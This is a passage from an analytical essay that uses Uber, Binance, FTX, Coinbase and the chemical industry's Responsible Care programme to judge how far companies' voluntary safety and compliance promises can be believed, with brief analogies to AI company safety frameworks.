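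Uber also obstructed the officials responsible for enforcing the rules. During raids on its offices in at least six countries, staff cut off access to company records. Kalanick himself gave the order to do so during a raid in Amsterdam. His spokeswoman said that the system used to cut off access deleted nothing, that Uber's legal department had approved it, and that he had never authorised any obstruction of justice. In several countries, Uber also used its technology to keep suspected inspectors from getting rides.

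In early 2016, after taxi drivers' protests in Paris turned violent, Kalanick and his colleagues discussed a counter-demonstration. MacGann wrote that they would look at ways to "keep folks safe". Kalanick answered that he thought it was worth it, and added, "Violence guarantee[s] success." His spokeswoman denied that he ever suggested exploiting violence at the expense of drivers' safety. The message is ambiguous about what he was prepared to risk, but he clearly saw a benefit in attacks on his own side.

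That same year the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, told Kalanick that people saw Uber as aggressive and advised him to stress the positives, which would make the company "seem cuddly". This advice fits the fourth stage of the pattern, in which a company presents itself as responsible. It concerned Uber's image and did not require the company to behave differently.

Uber responded to the leak by saying it had become a different company. Its spokeswoman, Jill Hazelbaker, acknowledged "mistakes" and said that 90% of its employees had joined since Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017. She also said that Uber had not used technology to block investigators since then. As Patell and Guest point out, an organisation's character can change with its leaders, so Kalanick's messages are weak evidence about Khosrowshahi's intentions. The 90% figure is weak evidence that Uber has changed, because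 a young company with high turnover would have replaced most of its staff in five years anyway. Two managers who appear in the leaked messages still held senior jobs in 2022. One of them, who was running Uber Eats, said he had been young and had too often followed "superiors with questionable ethics".

The leak is limited as evidence. It came from one lobbyist, who dealt with governments in conflict with Uber, and journalists chose which messages to publish. Kalanick's spokeswoman questioned the authenticity of many documents and complained that ICIJ had refused to let her side review them. The messages also show some disagreement inside the company. Plouffe said some people had "wanted to go too far" and he had objected, sometimes successfully.

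### The Safe Rides Fee

In 2014 Uber added a $1 Safe Rides Fee to each trip on its cheapest service in the US. On a help page titled *What is the Safe Rides Fee?*, Uber told riders that the fee supported "continued efforts to ensure the safest possible platform", and mentioned background checks, vehicle checks, safety education for drivers and new safety features in the app. Uber later raised the fee above $2 in some cities.

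The reporter Mike Isaac gave a different account in his 2019 book about Uber. Employees who had worked on the fee told him its main purpose was to add a dollar of pure profit to each trip, according to Business Insider's *Uber made nearly $500 million from a 'safe rides fee'*. Isaac wrote that the company never set the money aside for safety. One former employee told him, "We boosted our margins saying our rides were safer. It was obscene," a passage also quoted in Gizmodo's *Former Uber Employee Says ‘Safe Rides Fee’ Was the Rip-Off You Always Suspected*.

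Riders began suing Uber in December 2014, alleging that it had misled them about its "Safe Rides Fee" and background checks. Fortune's *Uber Will Pay Millions to Settle Safety Lawsuits* (2016) reported that in February 2016 Uber agreed to pay $28.5 million and rename the charge a "Booking Fee". The company said it was important for its language about safety to be "clear, precise and accurate". It also agreed to stop calling itself the "safest ride on the road" and its checks "industry-leading", according to Truth in Advertising's *Uber's "Safe Rides Fee"*.

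A federal judge refused to approve the deal that August. The settlement covered riders who had never paid the fee, ignored how many trips each person had taken, and might have been too small. The riders' lawyers set out a new agreement in their *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2017). Uber would pay $32.5 million to about 22.4 million people, who would get 25 cents for their first trip with the fee and 5 cents for each later one, an average of about $1.07 each. The court gave final approval in August 2019, according to Mealey's (2019).

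The motion also puts revenue from the fee between January 2013 and January 2016 at $470,706,387. The settlement was 6.9% of that. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise binds a company only if the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Uber denied any liability and argued that its actual spending on safety should count against the revenue. The case never went to trial, so no court decided how much of the money Uber had in effect spent on safety.

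The employees' description of the fee's purpose is hard to reconcile with what riders read on the help page, though there is some room for an innocent reading. A company that spends more on checks and insurance than it collects from a safety fee might say that the fee "supports" them even without a separate account. Of everything in Uber's record, the fee comes closest to the strong form of the commercial explanation, in which talk about safety is a way to sell something. The evidence comes from the people who designed the fee, and an outsider could not have learned its purpose from the public description.

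### Self-driving cars

Uber's self-driving unit repeated the company's early strategy with a more dangerous technology. In December 2016, it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without the permit California required for testing such cars. Uber argued that it needed no permit because a person behind the wheel was monitoring the car. Twenty other companies already had permits, including Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo that month. A week after the launch, the state revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. Uber then took them to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them.

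On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The federal National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its software was driving and, to avoid false alarms, had built in a one-second delay before hard braking.

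The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to make up for these weaknesses, but she was looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and Arizona for lax oversight. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the unit had no formal safety plan. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

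Uber then stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It put a second operator back in each car, removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, commissioned an outside review and set up a formal safety management system. These were serious changes, and Uber could have made most of them before the crash. The permit is the clearest example, since Google had held one since 2014. Uber sold the unit in December 2020, so nobody learned whether the reforms would have survived the pressure of running a commercial service.

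### Uber after 2017

Khosrowshahi promised a more responsible company, and some of his early decisions did involve a sacrifice. In 2018 Uber stopped forcing individual passengers and drivers who reported sexual assault or harassment into private arbitration, which had kept their claims out of court. Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, wrote in *Uber's record on safety is clear* that the company understood this could lead to mass lawsuits, and it did. In 2019 Uber published a report on deaths and serious sexual assaults connected with its trips, which few other companies had done.

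Both decisions look like costly signals, though Uber was under heavy public pressure when it gave up arbitration. Lyft did the same within hours, which suggests that keeping the old policy had begun to hurt both companies.

In August 2025 the New York Times reported, from court records in the lawsuits, that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct on US trips between 2017 and 2022. Uber had not published that figure. It had disclosed 12,522 serious sexual assaults in its safety reports for the same years.

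The two numbers measure different things. Uber sorts such reports into 21 categories and publishes only the five most serious. The larger number covers all 21, including flirting, staring and comments about someone's appearance. Nilles wrote that the vast majority of these reports were less serious and involved no physical contact. Most had not gone through the checks that Uber applies to its published data, and some came from people hoping for a refund. She argued that Uber publishes the five categories because they are the least subjective, and that it also acts on the others. For example, it may ban a driver after several minor complaints.

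This is a reasonable explanation for keeping the totals separate, but a weaker one for not publishing the larger total with a warning about its quality. "Vast majority" is also imprecise when the total is 400,000. If one report in ten involved physical contact, that would be about 40,000 reports, more than three times the number Uber disclosed. The public can't work out the true share from Uber's statement.

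Nilles also pointed out that Americans took 6.3 billion Uber trips in those six years, so all the reports together amount to about 0.006% of trips. She gave the rate for "the most serious reports" as one in 5 million trips, which would be about 1,260 reports. The 12,522 assaults in Uber's own published categories work out to roughly one in 500,000 trips, ten times that rate, so her figure must cover only part of what Uber itself counts as serious.

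Uber says reports of serious sexual assault fell by 44% between 2017 and 2022, which is its best evidence of improvement. It credits part of the fall to software designed to make safer matches between drivers and riders, for instance by sending experienced drivers to late-night requests from areas with many bars. Uber says the software alone lowered the rate of reports by 10%. If the overall figure is right, the post-2017 safety work probably prevented many assaults. But Uber collects and classifies the reports itself, and the pandemic changed who travelled and when, so some of the fall may have other causes.

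Juries have begun to decide whether Uber is liable for assaults on passengers. In September 2025 a California jury found that Uber had been negligent about a passenger's safety, but that its negligence was not a substantial factor in her assault. In February 2026 a federal jury in Arizona ordered the company to pay $8.5 million to a woman who said her driver had raped her. The jurors rejected the claim that Uber had been negligent, but held it liable because the driver was its "apparent agent", meaning that a passenger could reasonably believe he was acting for the company.

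The Arizona verdict is bad for Uber's business because the company has long described its drivers as independent contractors, and thousands of similar cases are pending. But the verdict doesn't show that Uber's safety work was a pretence. The jury sided with Uber on the most closely related question, whether the company had taken reasonable care.

The evidence from London is also mixed. In November 2019 the city's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence after finding that unauthorised drivers had added their photographs to other drivers' accounts and made at least 14,000 trips. Edelman had described the same weakness in Uber's identity checks four years earlier. Uber kept operating during its appeal, as the law allowed, and tightened its checks. In 2020 a court found it fit to hold a licence again.

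Uber has kept trying to change the law. In 2020, it joined Lyft and other app companies in spending more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. Voters approved it. The campaign was lawful, which is a real change from 2014, but Uber was again asking the public to remove a rule that threatened its business model.

### Is it wrong to break a law in order to change it?

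Uber's defenders can say that many taxi rules should have been abolished. Cities limited the number of licences, which made the existing ones very valuable and left passengers waiting. Pollman and Barry draw on a familiar explanation for why such rules survive. Taxi owners gain a lot from them, while each passenger loses only a little, so only the owners organise. A company that gives passengers an easy way to protest can correct this imbalance and succeed where legal methods have failed for decades. Car manufacturers, for example, tried for some fifty years, without success, to get US state laws repealed that forced them to sell through independent dealers.

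Edelman accepted that the new services' apps matched passengers with nearby drivers more efficiently than a dispatcher with a radio could, and that ratings discouraged both sides from failing to turn up. He also thought the companies were probably right that they needed no taxi permits, since in most places a taxi is a car that people can hail in the street. But he objected to companies ignoring other rules, such as those on insurance and vehicle inspections. These rules protect passengers and also people who never chose to use Uber, like a cyclist whom a driver hits. When a company ignores them, its prices are lower partly because other people bear the risk.

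The philosopher Robert Hughes argues more broadly in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* (2022) that in a democracy it is normally unethical for a business to break regulations in order to make them unenforceable. Doing so puts competitors who obey the law at a disadvantage, and the company uses its illegal business to build political support for changing the law. Hughes would allow exceptions where the political system is extremely corrupt, but otherwise he thinks a company that dislikes a rule should comply with it while campaigning against it.

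Hailo, a taxi app, fits Edelman's argument well. It came to New York in 2013 with $100 million in funding, a good record in Britain, and licensed and insured cars, but left the US in October 2014. Edelman attributes its failure to Uber's permanent cost advantage from using casual drivers.

A defender might answer that Hughes asks passengers to be too patient, since they may wait decades while an organised industry blocks reform. That argument has some force against limits on taxi numbers, but much less against requirements for fingerprint checks or proper insurance, which Uber also resisted. The comparison with civil disobedience, which Edelman also criticises, fails partly because people who break an unjust law on principle usually do it openly and accept the punishment, to persuade others that the law is wrong. Uber campaigned very publicly, but it also hid from inspectors and cut off their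 access to its records.

### Lyft, Hailo and the limits of one case

Weak enforcement and competition probably explain more of the conduct Uber shared with Lyft than Kalanick's character does. Lyft, which had different leaders but worked in the same market, offered unlicensed rides before Uber did. In 2014 New York's attorney general told a court that Lyft had "simply waltzed into New York" despite warnings from three agencies. The more extreme behaviour in the leaked files may owe more to Uber's culture. Edelman suspected that this behaviour was connected to the shared conduct, because a company that teaches its staff to ignore some laws can't easily teach them to respect others.

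Uber's history shows that a company can advertise safety to raise its profit margin, give up its caution within about a year because its rivals have none, and publish more about assaults than almost anyone else while leaving out most of the reports it receives. But it doesn't show how common any of this is. Uber's records are public because its conduct was bad enough to produce a whistleblower and thousands of lawsuits, and a company that behaved better would have left much less for outsiders to read. So we can't use Uber to estimate the most important number in the Bayes example, how often commercially motivated companies make what looks like a sacrifice.

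Looking only at surviving companies creates another selection problem. Hailo obeyed the rules and left the market, while Uber and Lyft broke them and stayed. Someone who studied only the survivors might wrongly conclude that people who start ride-sharing businesses don't care about the law.

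## Cryptocurrency: what the Binance and FTX cases show

In November 2023 Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to US crimes. Unlike Uber, Binance had to confirm in court what its executives had written to each other in private. The facts they admitted show that the company put growth ahead of the law and, for part of that time, told the public it was complying.

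### Why Binance kept its American customers

An exchange is a website where people trade digital currencies such as bitcoin. Binance opened in August 2017 and for years let anyone with an email address trade. Because it served Americans, US law required it to register with the Treasury and run an anti-money-laundering programme, which means checking who customers are, monitoring their transactions and reporting suspicious ones. Binance did not register and never reported a suspicious transaction to the Treasury. The IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023) reports that Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from US users between August 2017 and October 2022.

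Attorney General Garland described the executives' reasoning in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*. In 2019 Zhao told senior managers that the US accounted for 20 to 30% of Binance's potential revenue. Large American traders, whom the company called VIPs, were worth more than their fees, because an exchange works well only if someone is always ready to buy or sell. Zhao also admitted knowing that identity checks would drive some customers away. Uber had reasoned similarly in 2013, when it saw rivals winning passengers without the cost of licences.

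In June 2019 Binance announced that it would block Americans from its main site and open a separate, registered exchange for them. It blocked some, but executives, including Zhao, planned to help American VIP customers open new accounts in the names of offshore companies, and employees phoned them to encourage them to supply information suggesting that they were outside the US. That September, Zhao wrote in a chat that Binance would not have grown so big if it had blocked US users from the start, and that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

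More than a year after the announcement, an internal Binance monthly report still listed 16% of registered users under "United States", more than under any other country. The next report had no "United States" label and listed about 17% of users under "UNKWN". Binance hid its American customers, whereas Uber's regulatory entrepreneurship relied on customers who would campaign for it in public.

Binance's compliance staff understood the consequences. One of them joked in February 2019 that the company needed a banner reading "is washing drug money too hard these days". Between 2018 and 2022, Binance's trading system matched US users with users in Iran in more than $898 million of trades that US sanctions prohibited.

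Binance agreed to pay about $4.3 billion, roughly 2.7 times its profit from US users. Prosecutors gave it only partial credit for cooperation because it had been slow to hand over evidence, including recordings of meetings in which executives discussed US law. Zhao resigned as chief executive but remained the largest shareholder. He served four months in prison and, according to the law firm Reed Smith, agreed to a $50 million fine.

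A fine of 2.7 times the profit seems large enough to bind a company in Patell and Guest's model, but the profit from US users was only part of what Binance gained. As Zhao acknowledged in a chat, those users helped make the exchange big, and its size attracted traders from other countries.

### What prosecutors' records can and cannot show

Court records like these are better evidence of motive than almost anything a company publishes. Zhao and his colleagues wrote the messages for each other, investigators obtained them, and the company accepted the main facts in its plea. The records rule out an innocent reading of the June 2019 announcement, which an outsider at the time could reasonably have taken for reform.

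But prosecutors quote the most damaging messages, and a defendant who wants a settlement has little reason to argue about the wording. Officials also claim more in their speeches than the defendants admitted in their pleas. Zhao admitted failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, but he did not admit laundering money.

Later accounts can overstate the admissions. In a letter to Binance for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that the company and Zhao had pleaded guilty to charges that the exchange wilfully transferred nearly a billion dollars to Iranian entities. Binance had admitted to causing trades between American users and people living in Iran, which is a serious offence but not the same as sending money to Iranian organisations.

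The conduct that Binance admitted also ended in 2022, so the plea can't show whether the company meant the promises it made afterwards.

### "Regulatory maturity"

After the settlement, Binance pledged to enter a new phase of "regulatory maturity" (Schwartz and Weiss, 2026, *Binance fires top investigators who claim to have uncovered evidence*, Fortune). Its new chief executive, Richard Teng, had previously worked for financial regulators in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Noah Perlman, a former US prosecutor hired earlier in 2023, ran compliance. In November 2024, Binance said it would have 645 full-time compliance employees by the end of the year, an increase of 34%.

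Those salaries are a real expense, but they are weak evidence that the attitudes of Binance's managers had changed, because the settlement required the company to improve its compliance programme whether or not they wanted to.

The settlement also put Binance under two monitorships, meaning that independent outsiders supervise the company. Weiss (2026), in *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors*, named the monitors, who started work in 2024. Frances McLeod, of the consulting firm Forensic Risk Alliance, reports to the Justice Department. Sharon Cohen Levin, a partner at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, reports to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit.

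By September 2025 Binance was negotiating with the Justice Department to drop its monitor early, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). In October President Trump pardoned Zhao. Zhao's team had hired lobbyists in Washington, and Binance had helped World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, launch a currency. Blumenthal's letter says that Binance accounts held about 85% of that currency, and calls the partnership part of a successful influence campaign. Nobody has proved an exchange of favours. The White House said the previous administration had prosecuted Zhao as part of a "war on cryptocurrency". The pardon covers only Zhao, so Binance's guilty plea still stands.

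### The money that reached Iran

In February 2026 Schwartz and Weiss reported that Binance's own investigators had found evidence that more than $1 billion had reached entities tied to Iran through the exchange between March 2024 and August 2025. Schwartz and Weiss relied on internal documents and on sources who feared legal trouble if named. After the investigators reported their findings internally, Binance dismissed at least five of them, starting in late 2025. At least four senior compliance staff also left or lost their jobs within about three months.

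The reporters could not establish why Binance had dismissed the investigators. The company says it fired nobody for reporting possible sanctions violations. It also says that an internal review, conducted with legal advice, found no evidence that it had broken sanctions law.

Other newspapers, cited in Blumenthal's letter, soon reported that the total had risen to $1.7 billion and that two of Binance's business partners, Hexa Whale and Blessed Trust, had allegedly acted as intermediaries. Binance reportedly gave Hexa Whale VIP status although it suspected the firm of using false documents. EconoTimes' *Binance Investigators Link $1.7 Billion in Transfers to Iranian Wallets* (2026) reported that the investigators had linked about $1.2 billion of this to four accounts associated with Blessed Trust. Binance says it ended its relationship with Blessed Trust in January 2026.

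If these reports are accurate, part of the reform was real. The enlarged compliance department found the money, and a company that wanted only to appear compliant would probably not have hired people from law enforcement to look for it. If the dismissals were retaliation, managers did not want to act on what the department found. In 2023, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, concluded that Binance's management had taken steps to undermine the company's own compliance function, which makes retaliation more plausible but does not prove it.

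In September 2026 the Justice Department said that companies had used Binance to move $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency to Iran (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*). This figure may largely overlap with the earlier ones, so adding them together could count the same money twice. A week later, *Binance under US investigation for alleged Iran sanctions violations*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cited a source who said that prosecutors in Manhattan and Washington were investigating Binance itself. Binance replied that it had zero tolerance for sanctions violations and cooperated fully with law enforcement.

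On 9 October Tysen Duva, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, confirmed an investigation. The department was reviewing the Iranian transactions and Binance's compliance with the 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). Duva did not say that the company had broken the agreement. Manhattan prosecutors had asked a court to confiscate $61 million that they described as proceeds of black-market Iranian oil, but at that point they had not accused Binance or its employees of wrongdoing. The investigation could still end without charges. In March Binance had called an earlier report of a Justice Department probe "false" and filed a complaint, according to *Binance May Be Violating Sanctions Laws, Senate Democrats Warn* (Borter, 2026).

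*Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (International Business Times, 2026) summarised separate findings that the New York Times published on 1 December. José David Roa Santana, who oversaw part of Binance's Latin American business, had exchanged hundreds of thousands of dollars with users whose transactions were linked to suspected drug trafficking. He had also sent smaller sums directly to accounts that US agencies were investigating. Binance's internal investigation did not establish why, and the Times found no evidence of criminal charges against him.

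Binance took more than a year to restrict an executive's account after learning that US authorities had flagged it, according to 中财网's *币安高管涉毒贩资金交易 知情一年多仍未及时解雇* (2026). Internal investigators reopened the case in June 2026, and the company dismissed him on 19 August. An internal assessment had called him essential to the regional business and said he needed time to hand over his work. Binance's chief legal officer conceded that the dismissal took too long. The company eventually sent its findings to the Justice Department.

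The sums are tiny compared with the Iranian ones, but the case may be better evidence about the company's priorities. Binance disputes that it broke sanctions law or retaliated against its investigators, but not that it was slow to dismiss an executive with suspicious transactions. It seems to have delayed partly because he was valuable to the business, and in 2019 it had made exceptions for valuable customers. However, the scale of the concealment was very different, and this time Binance itself reported the matter to the authorities.

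### Do monitors change what companies do?

Binance's monitors were already in place for much of the period when the reported money reached Iran. Outsiders can't tell whether they achieved anything, because monitors report to the government in confidence. Weiss noted that both monitors had remained quiet in public. They may have warned officials privately or prevented other violations.

Blumenthal (2026) asked the Justice Department in April whether Binance had obstructed its monitor, whether the monitor had reported misconduct and whether anyone had discussed ending the monitorship early. The Treasury then wrote to Binance asking for records and for interviews with employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). The crypto news outlet Unchained described the letter as a demand that Binance comply with the monitoring programme.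 Binance answered that it considered this oversight important for strengthening its compliance. That is hard to take at face value, because eight months earlier Binance had been trying to get rid of the Justice Department's monitor, though even a reformed company might want to save the expense.

Two British banks that settled US cases in 2012 provide some evidence from longer monitorships. Standard Chartered's monitor found that the bank's software was failing to flag many suspicious transactions, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank another $300 million in 2014. HSBC also had a monitor. Yet in 2013 and 2014 it moved money for a fraudulent investment scheme after learning of the allegations against the scheme, according to the FinCEN Files, a leak of confidential bank reports that BuzzFeed News and ICIJ published in 2020. HSBC said it had met its obligations, and the Justice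 Department dropped its case against the bank in 2017.

Standard Chartered's monitor made a visible difference because a regulator was willing to punish the bank for what the monitor found. But a few cases can't show how well monitors work in general. Prosecutors impose monitors on companies with serious failings, which have the most room to improve and are already under pressure to do so. Any improvement under a monitor may therefore have other causes. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Justice Department start measuring whether its settlements with companies worked.

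Weiss's article quotes critics who say in general terms that monitors are expensive or ineffective. The Justice Department has also become less committed to them. In 2025 it ended the monitorship of the mining company Glencore early and dropped a requirement that Boeing have a monitor. If a company can hope to negotiate its monitor away, it has less reason to make changes that will outlast the monitor.

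### FTX, the exchange that asked for regulation

While Binance was avoiding US regulators, its competitor FTX was asking for more regulation. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX in 2019, testified to Congress several times in 2021 and 2022 and became one of the largest political donors in the country. He supported a Senate bill that would have put much of the crypto trade under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates markets such as grain and oil futures. The bill suited his business, since FTX had bought an exchange that already had CFTC licences. Some people in the industry also complained that it would burden rival trading systems that run on software without a central operator.

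FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and discovered that billions of dollars had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A few days later, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked him by message whether his calls for good regulation had been public relations. He replied that they were "just PR". He also cursed regulators and said they made everything worse.

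A confession made after a collapse is also unreliable, though many people understandably took this one as proof that his lobbying had been a pretence. Before November 2022 a reputation for responsibility was extremely valuable to Bankman-Fried, and afterwards he had none left to protect. Having lost everything, he may also have preferred to look like a shrewd cynic rather than a failed idealist. He was angry with regulators at the time, and later said that he had been venting, had not expected Piper to publish the messages and had put some things too strongly. Besides, he was confessing to insincere lobbying, which is legal, while denying that he had deliberately stolen customers' money.

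Suppose 60% of cynical founders would say something like this after such a collapse, and 30% of founders who had once been sincere would too. These figures are guesses, as in the earlier Bayes example. The confession would raise the probability that Bankman-Fried had been cynical from 50% to 67%, which is far from proof.

The evidence from Bankman-Fried's trial is better because it dates from before FTX's collapse. FTX had a system that automatically closed customers' losing positions before their debts grew too large, and Bankman-Fried praised it to Congress as a model for safer markets. His co-founder Gary Wang testified that FTX's code secretly exempted Alameda from this system and let it borrow up to $65 billion. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

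The code shows that he was not giving his own customers the protection he recommended to Congress. Even so, it doesn't prove that he opposed the bill he lobbied for, because he may have wanted the CFTC as his regulator and believed that it would never find the exemption. A company's request for a law is therefore weak evidence of sincerity unless its own practice matches the request.

### Coinbase

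Coinbase, the largest American exchange, also asked for regulation, and its conduct was more consistent with that request. It registered with the Treasury, obtained state licences and went public in 2021, which required it to publish audited accounts. In 2022 it petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments such as shares, to write rules for digital assets. When the SEC did not answer, Coinbase went to court.

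The SEC sued Binance and then Coinbase on consecutive days in June 2023. It accused Binance of misleading investors and mishandling customers' money, among other things. Its case against Coinbase was mainly about whether certain digital currencies and services counted as securities, a question on which judges disagreed. Coinbase had listed these currencies openly and argued its position in public.

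Coinbase's compliance record is still far from perfect. In January 2023 it agreed to a $100 million settlement with New York's financial regulator, half of it a penalty and half to be spent on compliance. Its customer numbers had grown much faster than its compliance department, and by late 2021 it had a backlog of more than 100,000 unexamined alerts about suspicious transactions. In 2024 Britain's regulator fined a Coinbase subsidiary £3.5 million for taking on high-risk customers. Under pressure from the regulator, the subsidiary had voluntarily agreed not to do this while it fixed weak controls, which makes the British case more troubling for anybody relying on company promises.

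These failures look more like neglect during fast growth than like Binance's concealment, but that may not reflect a difference in character. Coinbase's executives and offices were in the United States, where prosecutors could easily reach them, while Binance had no fixed headquarters and Zhao lived abroad. Coinbase had good commercial reasons to obey the law, even if its leaders cared no more about money laundering than Zhao did.

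### How the law moved, and what other companies could learn

Coinbase also spent heavily on changing the law. Along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto company Ripple, it was one of the main donors to Fairshake, a political fund that, with its affiliates, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. About $40 million of that was spent to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate's banking committee and criticized the industry. He lost, though Trump also won the state easily. Most of the fund's advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency, so they did little to persuade voters about it, but they showed other politicians that opposing the industry might hurt their chances of election. AI companies and investors have since set up political funds of their own.

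Enforcement changed quickly after Trump returned to office. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025 and its case against Binance in May. In April the Justice Department disbanded its National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team, whose deputy director had helped prosecute Binance.

In July Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The law gave the industry the legal recognition it wanted, but it also requires issuers to back their coins fully with cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets, publish what they hold every month and follow anti-money-laundering rules.

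Some of the dropped cases may have been weak. If the SEC was wrong to treat a currency as a security, a company that resisted was defending its rights rather than escaping punishment. Even so, Coinbase fared better by resisting than Kraken did by settling. Kraken, an exchange, paid the SEC $30 million in February 2023 and closed a service that paid American customers for locking up their digital currency. Coinbase kept a similar service running in most states and fought the SEC in court. Kraken reopened its service in 2025, after losing two years of business that Coinbase had kept.

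Binance's figures show how expecting weaker enforcement can make it profitable to break the law. A company that expected the same $1.6 billion profit and the same $4.3 billion penalty would expect to lose money by breaking the law if it thought its chance of paying was above 37%. At a 60% chance, the expected penalty is $2.6 billion. If the company thinks that lobbying or a new government will halve that chance, the expected penalty falls to $1.3 billion, which is less than the profit. This calculation leaves out the value of the market share the company would win in the meantime.

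Pollman and Barry thought that the threat of prison made executives more careful than fines did, and Zhao's pardon probably weakens that threat. He was pardoned after serving his sentence, but another founder could hope for a pardon before prison. Companies have less reason to think that the punishment for stealing from customers has become light. Bankman-Fried received 25 years, and in 2025 judges sentenced two other crypto founders, Alex Mashinsky of Celsius and Do Kwon of Terraform Labs, to 12 and 15 years for fraud.

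## Studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

To find out how voluntary programmes usually turn out, which the Uber and Binance cases can't show, researchers have compared companies that joined a programme with similar companies that stayed out. Most of this work is about pollution. Since 1987 the US government has collected reports of toxic emissions from individual factories, so outsiders can check what companies did after making a promise.

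These programmes are hard to evaluate mainly because companies choose whether to join. If members pollute less than non-members, the programme may have reduced their pollution, or companies that already polluted less may have been more likely to join.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash observed that such codes emerged in industries that the public and the government thought untrustworthy or inherently unsafe, a description that probably fits AI too.

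Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they prescribed activities without specifying results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much, so it could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks also let companies set their own thresholds and mostly let them judge for themselves whether they have met them.

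In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using emissions data for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

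Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the simpler comparisons, but not when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, in effect comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left. This stricter test had little data behind it because few companies joined or left; the programme had 130 members in the industry in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

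Over the same decade, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50%. But the rest of the industry improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at roughly their old rate, so the programme probably doesn't explain its members' cuts. The trade association could therefore have cited the industry's overall cut accurately and still misled people about the programme. An AI company's safety record could mislead in the same way if it improved for reasons unrelated to the company's framework.

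King and Lenox's results have some weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. If members had really started out cleaner, they would have had fewer easy improvements left to make. The statistical models also explained little of the year-to-year variation, partly because a plant's emissions tend to fall in one big step when it installs new equipment.

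### Why dirty companies joined

The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and did more of their business in chemicals. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But they also polluted more than similar companies and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry.

Economists call this adverse selection: a scheme attracts the people it least wants, because they gain the most from it. Health insurance is the usual example, since people who expect to fall ill are the keenest to buy it. Responsible Care offered a kind of insurance too. After an accident, or in court, a member could show that it had followed accepted practice. That was worth more to a company with a high risk of accidents and lawsuits, and the association neither screened applicants nor checked on members afterwards. (There is also an innocent explanation, which is that dirtier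 companies had more to learn from the others.)

Adverse selection makes membership less informative. King and Lenox used the term "smoke screen" because a common standard hides differences that outsiders could otherwise use to identify the worst companies. In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes and found that, for programmes without explicit sanctions, the more polluting firms were more likely to join.

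The Seoul commitments of 2024 also had no admission test or expulsion procedure, but adverse selection may matter less there because nearly all the leading AI companies signed.

### Pollution and accidents after 1990

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the estimated difference equals almost four years of cuts.

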